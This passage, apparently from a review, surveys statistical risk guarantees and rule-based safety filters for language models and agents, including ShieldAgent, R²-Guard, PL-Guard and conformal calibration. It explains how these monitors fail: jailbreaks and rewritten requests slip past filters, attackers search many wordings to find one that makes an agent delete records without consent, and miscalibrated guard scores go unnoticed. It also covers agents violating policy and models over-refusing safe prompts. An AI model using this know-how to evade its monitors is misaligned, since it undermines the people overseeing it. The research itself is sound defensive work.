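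*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to choosing a penalty weight. Users usually know what risk is acceptable, but many algorithms instead require a weight or a limit on divergence, which users have to find by trial and error. With this method, the user specifies the acceptable risk directly. The method needs an old policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is known to be safe enough and a new one that may not be. It caps the new policy's probability of each action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the results.

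Suppose an agent can either delete a record or ask the owner first. The old agent deletes it with probability 1%, and the new agent with probability 67%. With β = 2, the capped probabilities are 2% for deleting and 33% for asking, which rescale to 5.7% and 94.3%. With β = 10, the probability of deletion rises to 23%. The method finds the largest suitable β from records of the old agent's actions, giving more weight to actions that the new agent would take more often.

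Prinster and colleagues tested this on simulated molecular design. Without a limit, more than 80% of proposed sequences soon became unusable, while calibration let the user control this share. The theorem's bound is the chosen risk plus a small allowance for instability. The theorem also assumes exact weights for the old records, but these take too much computation, so the experiments used estimates.

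### A language model that can decline to answer

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to limit how often a language model states something false. Its loss is 1 if a reply contains any false claim and 0 otherwise.

Another language model rates each claim in a reply from 0 to 1, assuming the previous claims are true. The reply's score is the product of these ratings, so three claims rated 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 give about 0.68. The system removes every reply that scores below a threshold τ and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is the reweighting formula from posterior regularisation with an infinite weight on the rule "the score is at least τ".

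Sometimes no reply passes, so Emmenegger and colleagues let the system abstain, with an initial probability of 10%. An abstention always passes and counts as free of false claims. If every ordinary reply passes, the system abstains 10% of the time. If 2 of 20 sampled replies pass, it abstains with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%. If none pass, it always abstains.

The calibration has four steps:

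1. Sample 20 replies to each calibration prompt, then score them and label any false claims.
2. For each prompt and each possible τ, calculate the probability that the system would return a false reply.
3. Replace that probability with the highest value it reaches at τ or any higher threshold.
4. Choose the lowest τ for which the sum of these values over all *n* prompts, plus 1, is at most α(*n* + 1).

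The third step is necessary because a stricter threshold can make the system more likely to return a false reply. Suppose ten of the 20 replies to a prompt pass and two of those are false. The system returns a false reply with probability 0.09/0.55, or 16%. If a higher threshold removes five correct replies but neither false one, the probability rises to 28%.

Emmenegger and colleagues prove that the resulting system returns a reply containing a false claim with probability at most α, averaged over prompts and calibration sets. The prompts must be exchangeable, and for each new prompt the system must sample a new group of 20 replies and choose among the abstention and the replies that pass. For the ideal version, which draws from all the replies the model could give, they prove the bound only in the limit as the number of samples per prompt goes to infinity.

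The difference matters when good scores are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 passes. A group of 20 will usually contain no such reply, so the practical system abstains. The ideal system abstains 99% of the time if its initial probability of abstaining is 10%, but only half the time if that probability is 0.1%. In the other half, it returns a high-scoring reply of a kind that was probably absent from the calibration data. That reply may be false despite its high score.

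To examine this gap, they let the system draw up to 50 times, stopping when a draw passed. When they counted every unsuccessful search as a false reply, the bound failed at strict targets if the initial probability of abstaining was small, but held if it was 10% or 20%. When the system abstained after an unsuccessful search, the bound held at every setting they tried.

The main experiments used 682 requests for short biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the replies, GPT-4o scored them, and GPT-5.4 provided the labels. Each of ten random splits of the data used 50 prompts for testing and the rest for calibration. The average rate of false replies stayed within every target level on both tasks.

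With 632 biographies for calibration, however, the system cannot guarantee a target below 1/633 (0.16%) unless it always abstains. A target of one in a million would need about a million labelled prompts with 20 replies each. The guarantee also covers only what GPT-5.4 labelled as false.

The bound sets no minimum for how often the system answers. A system that declined nine questions in ten and included a false claim in half of its other replies would have a violation rate of only 5%. Emmenegger and colleagues compared their system with an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished reply. On mathematics problems, deletion left many solutions incomplete once the target for correct replies reached 60%, while the new method kept more solutions complete. On biographies, a model acting as judge preferred the replies edited by deletion when abstentions counted as replies. Excluding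 abstentions, the new system's answers were also slightly less likely to be completely true.

### How a bad weight can have a valid bound

Emmenegger and colleagues set τ from data, making almost no assumptions about the scorer, because real ratings are much less reliable than true probabilities. If each claim's rating were its true probability of being correct, given everything before it, the developer could set τ to 1 − α and skip the calibration. The bound held when Emmenegger and colleagues changed how they got ratings from GPT-4o and when they used smaller models for writing and scoring, and the usefulness of the replies changed only a little.

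The same applies if the score comes from weighted rules. Suppose a tenth of all deletion requests concern owners who have refused consent, and the developer wants wrongful deletions on at most 1% of requests. A well-chosen set of weights might give nearly all the refused requests low scores, so that calibration finds a threshold that meets this limit and lets through 95% of the legitimate requests. If the weights instead produce scores unrelated to consent, calibration has to block about nine requests in ten, legitimate or not, to bring wrongful deletions down to 1%. Both systems meet the 1% limit, but the second carries out only about a tenth of the legitimate deletions.

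A valid bound is therefore no evidence that a weight is sensible, and an outsider can check the bound without knowing the weight. But the threshold is valid only for the scores it was calibrated on. If the developer changes a weight afterwards, even to improve it, the old threshold may let through more violations, so the developer has to recalibrate.

The effect of calibration on safety depends on which error it limits. Einbinder and colleagues, for example, limit needless interventions rather than unsafe replies, so a poor score can reduce safety instead of usefulness. When they added random noise to their classifier's estimates, the share of harmless replies fell from 93.5% to 87.5% on one set of prompts but barely changed on another.

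### Returning a model only if it passes

A developer can also make a safety test the last step of training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines a measure *g* of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must satisfy

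Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where *D* is the training data and *a*(*D*) the model that the algorithm produces from it. It divides the data in two, trains a candidate on one part and calculates an upper confidence bound on *g* from the other. If the bound is at most 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Thomas and colleagues argue that soft constraints demand too much of users, who need expert knowledge or extra data analysis to balance the penalty against the main goal. They tested a standard algorithm, with a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective, against a Seldonian algorithm on simulated insulin treatment for diabetes. Despite the penalty, the standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which by the 3/*n* rule supports a failure rate below 1.5%.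 It found better treatments after one to five months of simulated data.

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" would also meet the condition, as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) acknowledges, so the developer must also judge whether an algorithm is useful. The paper suggests keeping the existing system when no solution is found, but this fallback is only as safe as that system.

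The condition limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, which is different from the chance that a returned model is unsafe. Suppose δ is 5% and training is so poor that 990 of 1,000 candidates are slightly unsafe. The test may pass about 50 of the unsafe candidates, along with the ten safe ones. Only 5% of the runs then return an unsafe model, which meets the condition, but more than 80% of the returned models are unsafe.

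*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this framework to language models. As in Safe RLHF, the average cost of the replies has to stay within a limit, here 0. During training, the method makes this condition stricter by adding a margin for uncertainty, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the final test. When δ is 10%, that test adds about 1.28*s*/√*m* to the average cost of *m* new replies to get an upper bound, where *s* is the standard deviation of their costs. If the average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 3, the candidate fails with 1,000 replies, where the upper bound is 0.02, but passes with 4,000, where it is −0.04.

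In 30 trials with δ = 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. Under the exact form of the 3/*n* rule, this result supports a rate below 9.5%, just enough to confirm the promised 10%. However, the trials were not fully independent because they drew their training data repeatedly from the same source.

The margin also relies on sample averages following a bell curve, an assumption that can be badly wrong when disasters are rare. Suppose one reply in 5,000 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of −0.1. The true average is about 0.1, which is unsafe. A sample of 1,000 replies has an 82% chance of missing the disaster, in which case every sampled cost is −0.1 and the model passes. The paper mentions Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which requires a known limit on the cost instead of a bell curve. With a limit of 1,000, it gives an upper bound of about 34 on the average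 cost for the same sample, so the model would fail.

### Hidden groups and deliberate attacks

A low overall violation rate can hide a group of users for whom the system often fails. If 2% of requests are in a rare language, and the agent mishandles 40% of those requests and no others, its overall rate is 0.8%, which meets a limit of 1%. Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantee is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population than for judging a particular action in a particular case.

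A developer can set a separate limit for each group. Thomas and colleagues used data from 43,303 students in Brazil to train a model that predicts university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian version kept the difference between the two groups' average errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence.

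Measuring the violation rate in each group requires knowing the groups in advance and having enough data on each. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% in all of 50 groups, a tester needs about 690 trials per group without a violation, or more than 34,000 in total. Even then, the rate can be higher in a group that nobody thought to test.

The sampling assumption fails when people search for failures. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the agent delete a record without consent, and the agent always responds the same way to a given wording. A test of 3,000 random wordings will find no violations 97% of the time. An attacker who tries 300,000 random wordings with a program has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on every record. The violation rate for that attacker's later requests is 100%, although the tester's bound of 0.1% was correct for ordinary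 requests.

Moderate changes in use are easier to allow for. If no request becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the violation rate can be at most ten times as high. No such limit applies to an attacker, who can send a request that was almost absent from the test as often as they like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* acknowledges that its guarantee assumes an unchanging mix of prompts, and that users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection. Monitoring can show that the mix has changed and the system needs recalibrating, but some violations may already have happened by then.

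A tester can treat a whole attack as one trial. If an attack program makes up to 1,000 attempts against each of 300 randomly chosen records and never succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed. This result is more relevant to security, but it applies only to that attack program. Flinkow and colleagues' networks, for example, mostly withstood one attack but almost never withstood another.

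## Weighted rules in safety filters for language models

A safety filter checks what a language model receives, writes or does during use. Some filters use another model to give a single verdict, safe or unsafe. Others make several narrower judgments and combine them with written rules, so that a reader can see which rule led to a decision. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) links categories of harm in a Markov logic network. Chen and colleagues, including Kang and Li, then built ShieldAgent, which applies the same kind of model to the actions of agents. Chatterji and colleagues based PL-Guard on ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities.

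Each system uses a model or tool to assign the predicates, connects them with rules, calculates a probability, and compares that probability with a threshold to make a decision.

| | R²-Guard | ShieldAgent | PL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates | Probabilities from existing classifiers | True or false, from tools and small models | Probabilities from a language model |
| Rules | Links between categories of harm, with learned weights | Rules from policy documents, with learned weights | Handwritten rules without weights |
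| Calculation | Markov logic | Markov logic | ProbLog |
| Decision | Unsafe if the probability is above 0.5 | Safe if the probability of acting minus that of not acting is at least ε | The most probable rule decides if it is above 0.5; safety rules come first |

### Linked categories of harm

R²-Guard's classifiers estimate the probability that a message is unsafe and the probability that it falls into each category of harm, such as self-harm or violence. Some of R²-Guard's rules connect a category to the unsafe label ("if self-harm, then unsafe"), and others connect two categories ("if self-harm instructions, then self-harm").

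For every combination of true and false values for these predicates, the system then multiplies the classifiers' probability for that combination by e^*W*, where *W* is the total weight of the rules the combination satisfies. The final probability that the message is unsafe is the sum of these products for combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the sum for all combinations. In one of Kang and Li's examples, the classifiers gave a probability of 0.48 and the rules raised it to 0.63, which moved the message across the threshold.

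The rules have less influence when the classifiers contradict each other. Suppose the classifiers give a message a 90% probability of self-harm but only a 5% probability of being unsafe, and the only rule is "if self-harm, then unsafe". A weight of 5 raises the probability that the message is unsafe to 33%, and an infinite weight, which makes the rule hard, raises it only to 34%, so the filter lets the message through in both cases. As in the earlier example of the owner's letter, the rule also holds when its condition is false, so the model can satisfy it by lowering the probability that the message is about self-harm.

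Kang and Li learned the weights in two ways. One used real messages with labels. The other used random scores for the categories and labelled a case "unsafe" whenever its highest score was above 0.5. The two methods performed about equally well on the two datasets used to compare them. Using random scores saves a developer the work of labelling messages, but it also means that a weight can come from a formula rather than anyone's judgement about harm. The weights from real messages tended to be higher for categories that often occurred together, with a correlation of 0.80. A high weight in this filter is therefore mostly a sign of a statistical link, and is a poor guide to how serious it would be to break the rule.

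The rules in R²-Guard improved detection. Kang and Li used a score that equals 1 if a filter ranks every unsafe message above every safe one. R²-Guard averaged 0.869 on six datasets, compared with 0.816 for a method that took the highest score from the same classifiers without rules. It also flagged 98.7% of harmful requests disguised with six kinds of jailbreak, compared with 74.7% without the rules.

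Two other attacks used a language model to rewrite the requests, and R²-Guard flagged only 58% of the rewritten requests in one and 38% in the other. Some of these were less harmful than the originals (one changed "grab the gun" to "grab the water gun"), so R²-Guard may have been right not to flag them. All the requests in these attack tests started out harmful, so a filter that flagged every message would have scored 100%.

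### Rules from a company handbook

ShieldAgent's rules come from documents such as the staff handbook of GitLab, a software company. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts the policies and translates them into logic. One of the resulting rules is almost the same as the consent rule and prohibits deleting confidential data without authorisation.

Even this short rule is ambiguous. Its list of predicates includes "user_authorized", described as the user having authorised actions on the data, but the formula uses "is_authorized_user". The first name suggests that the data's owner has consented, and the second that the person giving the instruction has permission to delete things. The difference may be only a slip, but a tool that checked permission would approve an administrator's request to delete a record even if its owner had refused.

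When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action and plans how to check their predicates. It can search the agent's history, call a content moderation service or ask a yes-or-no question of a small model that Chen and colleagues trained for this purpose. Every predicate is assigned true or false, so the rest of the calculation treats a doubtful guess the same as a fact from a database.

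The filter then compares two worlds that differ only in whether the agent acts. Suppose deleting a record breaks one rule of weight θ, and all the other rules hold either way. In Markov logic, the world with the deletion has probability 1/(1 + e^θ), and the world without it has probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ). ShieldAgent labels the action safe if the first probability minus the second is at least ε, a number that the user can adjust. For ε = −0.2, the condition is

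(1 − e^θ)/(1 + e^θ) ≥ −0.2

which holds when e^θ is at most 1.5, or θ at most 0.405. With this setting, a rule with a weight below about 0.41 can never block an action by itself.

| ε | Weight above which one broken rule blocks the action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.41 |
| −0.5 | 1.10 |
| −0.9 | 2.94 |

If an action breaks several rules, their weights add up, so three broken rules of weight 0.2 would block it at ε = −0.2. A rule in favour of the action subtracts its weight from this total and can outweigh a safety rule, as in the ticket example. A positive ε blocks even an action that breaks no rule, unless a rule in favour of it applies.

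These figures assume that the filter compares only two worlds, so that their probabilities add up to 1. If the filter instead divided by a total over every combination of the action and ten yes-or-no facts about the situation, the difference for the single rule "without authorisation, do not delete" would always be above −0.001. A filter with an ε of −0.2 would then never block anything. Checking a decision therefore requires knowing how the program calculates the total, as well as the weights and ε.

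### What the weights learn

Chen and colleagues learn the weights from actions with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". For each action, the loss is

max(0, −*y* × (probability of acting − probability of not acting))

where *y* is 1 for a safe action and −1 for an unsafe one. The loss is zero as soon as the difference has the right sign, however small it is. If an unsafe deletion breaks a single rule, a weight of 0.1 is enough, and training has no reason to raise it to 5. But with ε at −0.2, the same rule would then be too weak to block the deletion.

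Setting every weight to zero also gives a loss of zero, because it makes the two probabilities equal in every case. The filter would then approve every action for any ε of 0 or below. Training starts from random weights, so it is unlikely to end with all of them at zero, but a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful filter. A larger loss margin, chosen to match ε, would remove this problem.

Chen and colleagues avoid infinite weights because faulty rules would then cause false alarms. Even occasional errors add up when a policy has many rules. If 40 rules apply to an action and each wrongly flags 0.5% of safe actions, independently of the others, then about 18% of safe actions are flagged at least once.

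One comparison with ShieldAgent comes close to testing whether weighting the rules helps. In a method called Rule Traverse, GPT-4o checked the rules one at a time, and a single violation flagged the whole sequence of actions. Rule Traverse wrongly flagged about 17% of safe sequences, compared with 5% for ShieldAgent. The weights may not account for the whole difference, because ShieldAgent also used different tools to check the predicates.

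Lowering a bad rule's weight reduces its false alarms but doesn't correct the rule. Someone who later sees a weight of 0.1 can't tell whether GPT-4o misread the policy, the rule is unimportant, or training stopped early.

### How well ShieldAgent filters actions

Chen and colleagues tested the filter on sequences of actions in six web environments, including a shop, a map service and GitLab. They produced the unsafe sequences by attacking a web agent, either through its memory or through the pages it visited. The table gives averages over the two kinds of attack.

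| Filter | Accuracy | Safe sequences flagged | Violated rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in one prompt | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o, rule by rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% |
| GuardAgent, an earlier filter | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% |

ShieldAgent was clearly the best of the four, but it still failed to identify about one violated rule in ten. The last column matters for an audit because a filter that reports the wrong rule gives a misleading explanation. The benchmark pairs each safe sequence with an unsafe one. If the accuracy figure weights both kinds equally, ShieldAgent let through about 13% of the unsafe sequences.

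Chen and colleagues also ran each filter alongside a working agent, which received feedback from the filter after each step and could use it to change course. They measured the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with the policy. With ShieldAgent, this share rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab and from 68% to 81% on maps. The average over the six environments rose from 45% to 64%, so more than a third of the completed tasks still broke the policy. Compliance was probably so far below the filter's accuracy because a task has many steps and an agent may not follow the advice it gets.

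### Letting the strongest rule decide

PL-Guard checks a reply after a language model has written it. Its main version has 16 predicates, such as "the user asks for help with hacking" and "the reply gives steps or tactics". For each one, a language model reads the request and the reply and answers "True" or "False". PL-Guard takes the model's probabilities for these two words and rescales them to add up to 1. If "True" has probability 0.3 and "False" 0.1, the predicate gets a value of 0.75.

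A typical rule classifies a reply as unsafe if the user asks for help with hacking and the reply gives steps. ProbLog treats these two conditions as independent and multiplies their probabilities. If the model assigns each a probability of 0.7, the result is 0.49, just below the threshold, even though each condition is likely. If the two conditions always occurred together, the correct probability would be 0.7.

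The rules have no weights, so all the uncertainty comes from the predicates. In the main version, eight rules describe unsafe replies and five describe needless refusals. If any safety rule has a probability above 0.5, the filter recommends refusing or rewriting, however many rules against refusing also apply. Otherwise, it checks the rules about needless refusals and recommends a helpful answer if any of them is above 0.5.

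Chatterji and colleagues use the strongest rule so that low probabilities don't add up to a refusal. Suppose each of the eight safety rules has a probability of 0.1 and no two share a predicate. The probability that at least one holds is 57%, so a filter that used this total would reject the reply. Splitting a policy into more rules would then produce more refusals even if the policy's meaning stayed the same. However, if all eight rules have a probability of 0.45, at least one holds with probability 99%, but PL-Guard does not treat the reply as unsafe because it uses only the strongest rule.

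### PL-Guard on XSTest

The experiment used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", so the test penalises a model that refuses too much. Phi-3, a language model with 14 billion parameters, wrote the replies and assigned the predicates. A different model, Qwen3.5, graded the final replies.

| Method | Unsafe replies to 200 unsafe prompts | Refusals of 250 safe prompts |
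|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 (0%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Phi-3 as a judge | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) |
| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) |

PL-Guard gave 11 fewer unsafe replies than the judge but refused 23 more safe prompts. A judge with stricter instructions might have produced the same trade-off, so the comparison does not show that the rules caused the difference. The 0.5% rate comes from one failure in 200 replies. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound, this supports a rate below 2.35% with 95% confidence, and only for prompts like these.

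The size of PL-Guard's advantage over the judge also depends heavily on the grader. Besides Qwen3.5, Chatterji and colleagues used a simple program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The program counted 77 unsafe replies for the judge and none for PL-Guard, while Qwen3.5 counted 12 for the judge. With either grader, PL-Guard gave fewer unsafe replies than the judge. Chatterji and colleagues consider the program too crude to be the main measure, which seems right, but Qwen3.5 can make mistakes as well.

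They then varied the level of detail in the policy. With 4, 8, 16 and 24 predicates, the filter gave 4, 3, 1 and 1 unsafe replies and refused 41, 40, 36 and 36 safe prompts. More detail seems to help up to a point, but a difference of three unsafe replies could easily be chance. They also wrote these policies for XSTest, with help from GPT-5.5, and the main version has a rule for figurative language, which appears in many of XSTest's safe prompts. The filter may do worse on prompts its policy doesn't anticipate.

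### How often the predicates are wrong

Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that PL-Guard's predicate scores are not calibrated. A calibrated model is right in, for example, 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), Liu, Huang and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models, which are language models trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. They calculated each model's confidence as PL-Guard does, by rescaling the probabilities of the possible answers. They then grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

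The best model for user requests had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, and the best for replies had a gap of 11.4. On XSTest prompts alone, the gap ranged from 5.0 to 23.5 points. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most answers with over 90% confidence. Jailbreaks made this worse. In a jailbreak test, WildGuard, one of the better models, still recognised most harmful requests, but its gap grew to 34.9 points.

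Newer guard models have improved less than one might expect. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Reconstructed* an average gap of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.75 for their own model, the lowest in their comparison. Their model estimates how well a text fits each label, whereas most guard models predict the label directly. When they revealed prompts a few words at a time, some models jumped from low confidence to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. *ProbGuard* (2026), which proposes another method, also criticises risk scores based on a model's own confidence as unstable.

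Gaps of this size can change the filter's decision. Suppose PL-Guard's model gives each of two predicates a probability of 0.8, but such predicates are true only 66% of the time. The rule then gets 0.64 and the filter acts, but it would not act if the probabilities were correct, because the rule would get 0.44. Probabilities that were too low by a similar amount would let an unsafe reply through. Developers can partly correct these errors by using labelled examples to adjust the scores, which Liu and colleagues found helpful, but an adjustment fitted to ordinary prompts may not work for jailbreaks.

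These studies measured verdicts on whole messages, but a narrow predicate may be easier to judge. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) used a language model only to label events and a logic program to check rules about their order, such as "if a valid invoice arrives, the company eventually pays it". With this setup, even small models detected violations at least as well as the strongest models did when judging alone. Alamdari and colleagues prove their program sound under certain conditions, but a wrong label can still lead to a wrong verdict.

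In *Lean4Agent* (2026), a language model wrote 1,460 predicates to describe the steps of 12 agent workflows. People checked the predicates and found 36 errors (2.47%), and correcting them changed none of the verification results. This is encouraging, but the model described these workflows in advance, whereas a filter has to judge new and possibly hostile text each time. All 36 errors also made the conditions too weak, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety check.

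Even a low error rate adds up when a filter evaluates many predicates. If each of PL-Guard's 16 predicates were wrong 2.47% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of replies would have at least one wrong predicate. Most of these errors would probably not change the recommendation. To find out how many do change it, a tester has to compare the filter's final decisions with correct ones.

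### Making the questions easier

A developer can also design the predicates around what a model can answer reliably. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts with the whole policy as a single question. A strong model then rewrites or splits the question until a small, cheap model can answer the parts, and ordinary program code combines the answers. Other models search for cases where the program's result conflicts with the policy, and the strong model revises the program to handle them.

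Mazza and Levi use code because they find weighted rules too limited for many real policies. For instance, a policy may require a support agent to pass a customer to a colleague once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. Code can compare the messages one by one and count the repetitions. It can also use one answer to choose the next question.

The resulting programs gave much more consistent answers than models that judged each case as a whole. On a task of identifying which parts of a screen a user meant, two models running such a program changed their answer at least once in five runs for 5% to 7% of the cases. Two stronger models that judged each case as a whole changed theirs for 26% and 37%. Consistency makes an audit easier, because a second run is likely to reproduce the original decision, but a program can also repeat the same mistake on every run. With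 the weakest model, average scores on the four tasks ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 out of 1. Mazza and Levi also point out that a program's correctness depends on how the strong model reads the policy, and that nobody yet knows how to verify such programs.

### What an outsider can recompute

If a developer discloses the predicate values, the rules and the threshold, anyone can repeat the rest of the calculation, and for some of PL-Guard's decisions a pocket calculator is enough. Chatterji and colleagues give the values of their simplest policy's four predicates for two XSTest prompts.

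The original reply to the question about blowing up a balloon was a refusal. The model assigned a probability of 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is harmless". Their product, 0.54, put the rule against needless refusals above the threshold, so the filter correctly recommended a helpful answer.

The other prompt was a question about how to get someone else's official record. The model gave "the request is harmful" a probability of 0.060 and "the reply gives harmful instructions" 0.107. The product is 0.006, so the filter did not change the reply, and the grader counted the final answer as unsafe. The multiplication is correct in both cases. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the second result to the predicates and suggest adding new ones, such as whether the user has authorisation. They also think the grader's verdict is debatable, because the answer only directed the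 user to the responsible government office.

Repeating the calculation would reveal an arithmetic error or a rule changed after approval, but not that 0.060 should have been 0.6. To find that out, the checker has to read and judge the request, or ask another model, which may also make mistakes. Similarly, with ShieldAgent, a checker could confirm from the weights and ε that the filter should have allowed a deletion, but not that the owner had authorised it.

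For this reason, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filters such as ShieldAgent cannot guarantee compliance, however explicit their rules are. It recommends removing the model from the check wherever possible. In one of its examples, an airline's agent must not cancel a flight if the passenger has already flown part of it. A program can look this up in the booking system before it cancels the flight, just as it can look up the consent field before it deletes a record.

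Hong and colleagues examined the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents and found that programs could enforce 74% of them. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the commands that the agent sends to other software. When the requirements appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Programs prevented a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because having a command blocked prompted them to try something else.

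The 74% figure applies to agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, and it would probably be much lower for a general chatbot. No database records whether a reply is abusive or whether a question about poison comes from a novelist. A model has to assign such predicates, and only tests against human judgement can measure its error rate.

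## Whether people can audit rules and weights

The argument for checkability also assumes that someone other than the maker can confirm what the rules do. A program can repeat a filter's calculation, but an audit usually also needs a person who understands the rules. The audit involves three tasks, which for the records agent are:

- Judging meaning: whether "if Delete then Consent" says what the company's policy requires.
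- Predicting behaviour: whether all the rules together ever let the agent delete a record without consent.
- Tracing a decision: why the agent deleted record 17 yesterday.

Soft rules make outputs easier to trace, because each rule adds a definite amount to a total. But they make outputs harder to predict, and they do little to help a reader judge what the rules mean.

### Judging whether a rule says what was meant

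Much of the research on how people read formal rules concerns temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Engineers use it to specify what a robot or program may do over time. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied one version, linear temporal logic, in *Little Tricky Logic*. They began the study after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. They collected typical errors from 90 students, then asked three more groups to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

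| Group | Wrong answers when reading formulas | Wrong answers when writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, a formula applies only to the first moment. The rule "if the agent deletes a record, the owner has consented" would then restrict only the agent's first action. About half of the 57 students misread "until". In this logic, "keep the record until the owner consents" requires the owner to consent eventually, so no agent could satisfy it if the owner never did.

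Rules in PSL and Markov logic don't normally use these terms, so people reading them avoid these mistakes. But soft logic has its own conventions that the text of a rule doesn't show, such as an "and" that averages the truth values of its parts.

A proof doesn't reveal that a rule is wrong, because a verifier checks only the formal rule, not the intention behind it. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review in which one person compared the specifications for 300 programming problems with the problems' English descriptions. Nine of the 14 faulty specifications were found only through this review, even though each of the nine already had a proof.

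People miss errors too. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that automated tests found five faulty specifications that human labelling had missed. Such tests check that a specification accepts correct results and rejects altered ones. Suppose a program has to find the items that two lists share, but its specification requires only that every item in the result appear in both lists. An empty result would always pass. A test that removes items from a correct result would expose this fault.

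A reader who knows what a rule should mean may think it means that even when it doesn't. *claimcheck* (2026) presents a tool that tries to prevent this. A language model restates the specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, and the tool then compares the restatement with the requirement. For the rule with the missing "always", the restatement might be "if the agent's first action is a deletion, the owner has consented", and even a reader without training in logic could notice the mistake.

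### Predicting what a set of rules permits

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to predict how robots would play capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, which can also express time limits and measurements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, which meant avoiding the opposing robots, reaching the flag and bringing it home. If not, they had to say whether the rules allowed a loss or were impossible to satisfy. Each person judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60.

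Participants averaged 45% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so a person who approved every one would have scored about 50%.

Participants were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This bias towards approval is a serious problem for a safety audit, which is meant to find cases where the rules allow a failure.

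The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the mistakes. People who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems) scored somewhat higher. But the 13 participants most familiar with these methods were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

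According to MIT News (2023), the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those of real systems. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable or made similar claims. None of the papers had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's accuracy with active learning, in which students work through examples themselves. Each of the 55 participants judged ten cases in a similar game, this time choosing only between valid and invalid. One group just read the rules. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes before approving a rule set, or one losing route before rejecting it. For one of these groups, software checked that each route obeyed the rules.

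Accuracy was 62% for people who only read the rules, 66% for those who drew routes and 67% for those whose routes the software checked. The overall average was 65% (standard deviation 15 points). Drawing routes about doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy between groups were not significant. With only about 15 people in each group, a ten-point improvement could easily have gone undetected. Expertise had no significant effect either. The 65% is hard to compare with the 45% in the earlier experiment, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

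The routes people drew help explain why active learning had so little effect. When the rules allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved them were more likely than those who rightly rejected them to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to find three winning routes, but this didn't rule out a losing route that the rules also allowed.

It is unclear how general the bias towards approval is. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rule sets. But Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data from Greenman and colleagues and found a pattern similar to the one in their own study.

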